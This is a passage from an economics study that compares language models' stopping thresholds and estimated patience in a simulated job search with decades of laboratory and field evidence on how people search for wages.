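Buchanan and Foster think the preference for a label has no economic consequence, because it appears only when the two portfolios are identical. Their own estimates give some reason to doubt this. Gemma 4's score implies a preference for one label of at least 8 logits (the internal scores behind its answers), while an extra percentage point of return adds only about 1.5. If the preference were equally strong in other questions, as their correction for option order assumes, it would outweigh more than five percentage points of return. If it weakens when the options differ, the problem is smaller, but the correction's assumption is false. Asking every question in both orders removes the bias if its strength is constant, but the job-search experiment had no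 such safeguard, because "yes" always meant taking the job.

The most useful part of the study for job-search researchers may be its check on the method. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a known level of risk aversion, then estimated that level from questions it hadn't seen. The estimates were 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045 and 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001. No one appears to have done this for patience in a job search. A researcher could train one copy of a model to search with β = 0.8 and another to accept any above-average wage, then run the usual estimation on both. If the estimates of β looked equally convincing for both copies, the method couldn't distinguish a preference from a rule of thumb.

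### Why the direct and search-based estimates disagree

The two kinds of patience estimate differ greatly. The table converts each estimate into what 100 due in a week would be worth today, and into the threshold it would produce in the baseline example if nothing else affected the choice. The third row uses a questionnaire in which other researchers asked a small Qwen3 model to choose between smaller sums now and larger sums later.

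| Model and task | Value today of 100 due in a week | Threshold in the baseline example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, money now or later | 99.93 | 172.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, money now or later | 99.78 | 172.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, money now or later, no reasoning | 89 | 169 |
| Gemma 3, job search | 24 | 147 |
| Phi 4, job search | 0.001 | 110 |

Time preference of the size that Fish and colleagues measured would have almost no effect on a job search with daily offers. A worker with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's interest rate should hold out for almost exactly the same wage as a perfectly patient one. The search estimates therefore probably reflect something besides time preference. That may include behaviours seen in the stopping experiments, where models used fixed routines, reacted to prices in the wrong way and settled near the middle of a range.

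The obvious objection is that these are different models. Cook and colleagues tested fairly small open-weight models, while Fish and colleagues tested commercial ones, and no model appears in both studies. Older and smaller models may well be less patient. But they would have to be less patient by an extraordinary amount. With an interest rate ten times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, a worker's threshold in the baseline example would still be 172, and with a rate a hundred times as high it would be 166. The Qwen3-4B result points the same way, because that model is smaller than any in the job search and answered without reasoning. Its median answer was far more impatient than those of the commercial models, yet it still converts to a threshold well above Gemma 3's. (Its most extreme answer was about as impatient as Gemma 3's job-search estimate, so the two sets of results do overlap at the edge.)

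A harder objection is that a model may not have one attitude to delay. It could be patient when advising a user about money and impatient when playing an unemployed worker, and both estimates could be right. The answer formats also differed, since Fish and colleagues asked for an explanation along with the choice, while the plain models in the job search could give only one word. Comparing averages across studies can't rule out that the role or the answer format affected the estimates. The inference is therefore fairly strong for the job-search estimates as a group and much weaker for any single model, including Gemma 3, whose choices fit impatience best.

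One more question to Gemma 3 would help show whether impatience makes it stop searching. The prompt could keep the benefit of 100, the 5% daily chance of ending and the one-word answer, but remove the search. The worker would choose between a permanent job at 143 a day starting today, and 100 today followed by a permanent job at 150 a day starting tomorrow. A risk-neutral worker with Gemma 3's estimated β of 0.82 should take the 143, because the second option is worth only about 139 a day to them. A patient worker should wait, because they would value that option at 147.5 a day. If Gemma 3 chooses to wait here but still accepts 150 in the search, impatience doesn't explain why it stops.

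## How people behave in the same problem

A language model that accepts 147 a day when it should hold out for 173 might be called impatient, so it is useful to compare it with people. Economists have run search experiments on people since about 1980, usually with students playing for small sums. In these experiments, people earn nearly as much as they would under the best policy, and more of them stop too early than too late. Unemployed workers in surveys, by contrast, hold out for more than is optimal in the standard search model.

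### Searching for pay in a laboratory

Braunstein and Schotter ran one of the early experiments, reported in *Labor market search* (1982). Participants who decided to search received another offer at once. Tests of the results didn't reject the theory of a risk-neutral searcher. In a related experiment published a year earlier, the same researchers asked people for their reservation wages, which fell as the search went on.

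A falling reservation wage can be reasonable, because participants know that a session has to end. Cox and Oaxaca (1989), in *Laboratory Experiments with a Finite-Horizon Job-Search Model*, therefore built a deadline into the task, so that the best reservation wage also falls as it approaches. A search lasted up to 20 periods. Offers arrived at random, and each was a whole number from 1 to 10, all equally likely. Participants who accepted an offer earned that wage in every remaining period. Search lengths and earnings agreed closely with the theory.

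That agreement turned out to be weak evidence. In *Direct Tests of the Reservation Wage Property* (1992), Cox and Oaxaca pooled 1,080 searches from their experiments and found that 76% ended when a risk-neutral optimiser would have stopped. A naive rule, which accepts any wage of 6 or more until the last period, correctly predicted when 75% of the searches ended. The average offer was 5.5, so this rule amounts to accepting any above-average offer. A language model using the same rule could also show a clean threshold.

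To separate the two, Cox and Oaxaca had 30 students commit to a minimum wage before each draw. The stated minimums fitted neither the risk-neutral optimum nor the naive rule. They did fit a theory that allows for risk aversion, but that test required only that average reservation wages be no higher than the risk-neutral ones, so students with a hidden cost of searching would have passed it too. The students earned $21.44 on average for about an hour. With the same luck, they would have earned $22.44 by playing the risk-neutral strategy perfectly, so their mistakes cost them about 4%.

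Having to commit to a minimum also seemed to change how long people searched, though the effect wore off during the session. A researcher who asks a language model for its threshold should check for a similar effect.

### Why people stop early

*The Relationship Between Risk Attitudes and Heuristics in Search Tasks* (Schunk and Winter, 2007) tested whether risk aversion explains early stopping. In the experiment, 68 students in Mannheim shopped for an item worth €500 to them. Each price quote cost €1, prices averaged €500 with a standard deviation of €10, and shoppers could go back to earlier quotes. After unlimited practice, each student played 10 or 11 games and was paid for one of them. The best policy is to buy at €490 or less.

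Of the 64 students in the analysis, 55% behaved as if they would accept more than €490, 42% held out for less, and 3% used exactly €490. They looked at an average of 5.07 prices per game, compared with 5.85 under the best policy. Schunk and Winter also measured each student's risk aversion with a series of lotteries and found no detectable relation to when the student stopped. Students with greater loss aversion, a stronger reaction to losses than to equal gains, stopped earlier. The lotteries involved much larger sums than the search, so their measure of risk aversion may not apply to it. Still, the result is a reason not to treat early stopping in a language model as risk aversion without a separate test.

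Stopping too early also loses less money than stopping too late. A shopper who buys at €495 or less earns about €8 per game instead of €9, while one who holds out for €485 earns only about €5.40 (slightly more with the guarantee that nobody could end up owing money). The same holds in the baseline job search, where setting the threshold 28 below the optimum, at 145, lowers expected income by 5%, while setting it 28 above, at 201, lowers expected income by 12%. A searcher who isn't sure of the right threshold therefore has a good reason, unrelated to patience, to set it low.

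People can also tire of waiting. Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2009), in *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, had students at New York University wait at a screen for offers, which arrived after a random number of seconds. An offer's value shrank by about 3% each second, and in the basic version each second also cost a small fee. When an offer came, but before seeing it, the student stated the lowest amount they would take. The computer accepted any offer above that amount and paid it in full, so students could only lose by misstating their minimum. Each student did 15 searches and earned about $16 on average.

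The students' first reservation wages were close to the best one, averaging 102% of it. They then lowered their reservation wages during a search, although the best one stayed the same. They raised them again at the start of the next search, so they probably had not learned something discouraging about the offers. Brown and colleagues also ran one version without the fee and another in which offers came immediately for a fee.

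| Version | Best reservation wage (average) | Stated reservation wage (average) | Average fall during a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting and a fee | 13.42 | 9.90 | 2.24 |
| Waiting, no fee | 15.19 | 13.48 | 2.71 |
| A fee, no waiting | 11.18 | 12.61 | 1.83 |

People asked for too little when they had to wait and perhaps too much when they didn't, though only the gap in the first row remains clear after allowing for differences between individuals. Brown and colleagues estimate that reservation wages fell more than twice as fast with waiting alone as with fees alone, and conclude that the wait was the main cause. A preference for getting money sooner can't explain much of this, because students were paid the total from all 15 searches, and stopping a search sooner brought that payment forward by only seconds. An economist who knew only the reservation wages could easily have mistaken a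 dislike of waiting for steep discounting.

In another version, offers kept their value, but the search could end at random. Reservation wages fell by 0.148 per second, nearly as fast as the 0.159 when offers shrank in value. People seem to treat a chance that the search ends much like discounting, as the theory says. The Federal Reserve prompt relies on the same equivalence, but most of the models barely reacted to the chance of death.

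### Practice helps, at least in some tasks

Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning When to Stop Searching*, studied a different stopping problem. A player opens 7 or 15 boxes one at a time, sees the amount of money in each, and wins only by stopping at the largest amount in the whole set. Players didn't know the distribution of amounts at first, but it stayed the same from game to game, and after each game they saw what every box contained.

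The game's 6,537 unpaid players played it 48,336 times. They won more often with experience, and their estimated thresholds came close to the best ones after only a few games. Earlier experiments had found no such learning, even with payment and extra feedback. Goldstein and colleagues think this may be because participants in those experiments already had information about the distribution, so they had less to learn from playing.

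The job-search prompt also gives the distribution, so practice might help a model less than it helped these players. Each question came in a new conversation, so the models had no chance to practise, and their answers are better compared with a person's first attempt than with an experienced player's. In the crystal-fusing game, language models tended to get worse with repetition, unlike people.

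### What unemployed workers ask for

Laboratory searches last seconds or minutes. To study real job searches, Davis and Krolikowski (2024), in *Reservation Wages Revisited*, surveyed about 2,500 people in Illinois who had permanently lost their jobs and were receiving unemployment benefits. They asked each person the lowest wage they would accept for a suitable job, and asked again up to twice at random intervals. They compared the answers with the predictions of a standard search model in which benefits run out after six months and workers are moderately risk-averse.

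| | Workers in the survey | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation wage early in unemployment, compared with the old wage | 4% lower | 25% lower |
| Weekly fall in the reservation wage | 0.28% | 0.685% |

These workers were choosier than the model at the start and lowered their reservation wages more slowly. At the weekly rates, reservation wages fall about 7% over 26 weeks for the workers and 16% for the model. Anchoring on their old wage would explain the workers' answers more simply than unusual patience would. Other studies that Davis and Krolikowski discuss also find that job seekers are too optimistic about their chances.

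The theory did better at predicting changes. In an earlier survey in New Jersey, where benefits lasted up to 99 weeks, reservation wages fell by only 0.056% a week. The model predicts a slower fall when the end of benefits is further away. The Illinois workers expected to lower their reservation wages by 0.34% a week if they stayed unemployed, which was close to what they then did.

Survey answers about reservation wages are informative even though they don't bind anyone. Davis and Krolikowski found that early reservation wages predicted pay in the next job better than pay in the previous job did. *Reservation Wages and Labor Supply* compared survey answers with the lowest pay that the same people would take for a one-hour job in an online experiment. Among the unemployed, each extra euro in the survey answer was associated with about one extra euro in the experiment.

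Even so, people often accept less than the minimum they stated. Hall and Mueller (2018), in *Wage Dispersion and Search Behavior*, used the New Jersey survey to argue that people do this because other features of a job, such as a short commute or pleasant work, can make up for low pay. They estimate that the value of these features varies more between the offers a person gets than the wage does (a standard deviation of 0.34 in logarithms, compared with 0.24). This also helps to explain why job seekers seem to accept offers quickly. If the wages open to a given person vary less than economists had thought, that person gains less by waiting for a better one and may accept quickly without being impatient.

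The jobs in the Federal Reserve prompt have no features except a wage. A model might still assume that work has other benefits, which should make it readier to accept a job than to sell an asset. But four of the seven models looked choosier as job seekers than as asset owners, so this assumption can't be the main reason for the low thresholds.

### Human search costs also depend on context

Estimates for people are unstable too, so a change in a model's β with the story or the size of the benefit isn't enough to show that people have real preferences and models don't. In *Search Costs and Context Effects*, Karle, Kerzenmacher and colleagues (2024) paid online workers to find a low price in up to 100 shops. To see each price, workers had to type a 16-digit code, which took about a minute. The effort was the same for everyone, but prices and possible savings were up to seven times as high in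 some versions as in others.

A shopper with a fixed cost per search should search more when the savings are larger, but the workers in Karle and colleagues' experiment searched about as much when prices were scaled up. As in McCall's first model, the inferred search cost equals the expected gain from one more search. Multiplying every price and the reservation price by seven also multiplies that gain by seven, so someone who searches exactly as much as before will seem to have a search cost seven times as high. The estimated cost in the experiment rose even more, by 795%, to $3.79 per search at the highest scale. The time each search took was worth about $0.16 to the workers.

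Karle and colleagues explain this by relative thinking, which makes a saving of $5 feel smaller when prices are high or vary widely. When they added this tendency to the model, the estimated cost fell to between $0.17 and $0.20 and no longer depended on the scale. They adjusted the theory of choice but kept the idea that people have a stable cost of effort. In principle, a researcher could do the same for a language model whose β depends on the benefit, but would have to show that the adjusted theory also predicts new choices.

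The same manipulation would be a good test for language models. Suppose the baseline example paid a benefit of 700, with offers averaging 1,050 and a standard deviation of 210. An impatient worker whose threshold was 145 should now have a threshold of 1,015, exactly seven times as high. A patient worker with a hidden cost that stays at 233 a day should hold out for about 1,170, because the cost matters less next to the larger wages. But a model that responds to relative amounts, as people seem to, would also choose 1,015 and look impatient.

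A wrong model of search can still make useful predictions. In *Evaluating Search Cost Models*, Düll, Karle and colleagues (2025) used a similar task but didn't tell some participants how prices were distributed, which the standard model assumes shoppers know. They used the estimated search costs to predict how much people would search and what they would pay, including under other price distributions. The predictions were about as good for uninformed participants as for informed ones. An estimated β could also be useful for prediction, even if it isn't a real preference. A researcher could test this by estimating β in some scenarios and using it to predict a language model's answers in others. The predictions would probably fail for Phi 4, because its β changes so much with the benefit.

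### Discount factors for people

Economists usually report people's discounting per month or per year, whereas the job-search prompt uses days. In the baseline example, a β of 0.8 gives a threshold of 145 if it applies per day, 171 if per month and 172.8 if per year. Comparing a model's daily 0.8 directly with a person's yearly 0.95 therefore makes the model look far more patient than the estimate implies.

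Brown and colleagues cite annual discount rates of 5% and 12% as examples from studies of real job search. Researchers often assume such rates rather than measure them, because of the identification problem that Flinn and Heckman described.

The closest human counterpart to the models' β is in Houser and Winter's *How Do Behavioral Assumptions Affect Structural Inference?* (2002), which estimated discounting from how people searched. Sixty-eight University of Arizona students did a shopping task much like the one in Mannheim. Half of the shops had the item available immediately. At the others it took 14 days, and a student who bought there also waited 14 days for their earnings. The students earned about $20 on average, and the researchers guaranteed the delayed payments.

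For each student, Houser and Winter looked for the discount factor that matched the most decisions. The average for a 14-day delay was 0.65 when they assumed optimal search and 0.70 when they allowed for rules of thumb. The table spreads these figures evenly over the 14 days and compares them with the field rates and Gemma 3.

| Estimate | Value today of 100 due in a week | Threshold in the baseline example |
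|---|---|---|
| 5% a year, field studies | 99.90 | 172.9 |
| 12% a year, field studies | 99.77 | 172.8 |
| 0.70 over 14 days, Houser and Winter | 84 | 167 |
| 0.65 over 14 days, Houser and Winter | 81 | 166 |
| Gemma 3, job search | 24 | 147 |

Gemma 3 still looks much less patient than the students, but the students' figures are implausible too. A discount factor of 0.65 per fortnight would make $100 a year away worth less than a cent today. Either people don't discount at a constant rate, or something besides time preference made the students stop early. Houser and Winter assumed risk neutrality, but noted that risk-averse students would also stop early and so look less patient.

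Their comparison of decision rules points to another cause. Optimal search matched at most 88% of the students' decisions, while a simple rule matched 96%. A shopper following that rule aims to save 5 tokens and lowers the target by one token with each search. The choice of rule made a large difference to the estimates for individual students. Estimates that assumed optimal search had no significant relation to scores on a questionnaire about how much the students considered future consequences, but estimates that allowed for rules of thumb did. A preference audit that assumes optimal search could similarly get the average roughly right and still misjudge an individual model.

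### Which comparisons with models hold

We can reasonably compare people and models by how much income they lose by stopping at the wrong time, because this doesn't require a theory of why they stopped. The students in Cox and Oaxaca's experiment lost about 4%. In the baseline example, Gemma 3's typical threshold loses about 4% and Phi 4's about 12%. Similar mistakes can lose different amounts of income in different tasks, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that Gemma 3 searches about as well as the students and Phi 4 does worse.

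All seven models with an estimated β typically stop too early, whereas some people stop too early and others too late. If 55% of people stop early, as Schunk and Winter found, seven people chosen at random would all do so only about 1.5% of the time. The models therefore look more uniform than people, but three of the seven are versions of Phi 4, and the estimation excluded thresholds too high to fit any β.

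The claim that models discount the future more than people do is much harder to justify. Converting everything to days makes the units comparable, but the field rates describe time preference, while the models' β is inferred from stopping decisions, which have many other causes. Houser and Winter's estimates are a fairer comparison, but their students chose between real payments now and in two weeks, while the models were told to maximise lifetime income and received no real payments.

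The lack of pay may matter less than it seems, because Goldstein and colleagues' players learned to stop at nearly the right time without earning anything. A clear goal can be enough. Waiting is a more serious difference, since models don't experience it and it changed what people asked for in Brown and colleagues' experiment. The version with immediate offers is therefore the better comparison. In that version, people asked for slightly more than the best reservation wage, while the models ask for less. A dislike of waiting may explain why people settle, but it can explain why the models do only if they are imitating people who wait.

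The Federal Reserve experiment also can't show whether models lower their standards during a search, as people do, because it never made them search for more than one day. Comparisons with the Illinois workers fail because those workers could judge offers against their old wage, and the prompt doesn't mention one. Adding "your last job paid 180 a day" wouldn't change the best threshold of 173, but it might raise a model's threshold for the same reason that it seems to raise a person's. Falk, Fehr and Zehnder's experiment gives another reason to expect such effects, since minimum wages led people to refuse offers they would otherwise have accepted.

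The cleanest way to compare people with the models would be to give people the same prompt. A researcher could show volunteers the baseline example, ask about each wage in random order, and pay them according to a simulation of the search their answers imply. Nobody would have to wait, and people and models would have the same information and stated goal. If the volunteers typically switched from no to yes at about 150, Gemma 3's switch at 147 would be ordinary human behaviour. If they switched at 170, there would be a real difference between the model and people, though not necessarily in patience.
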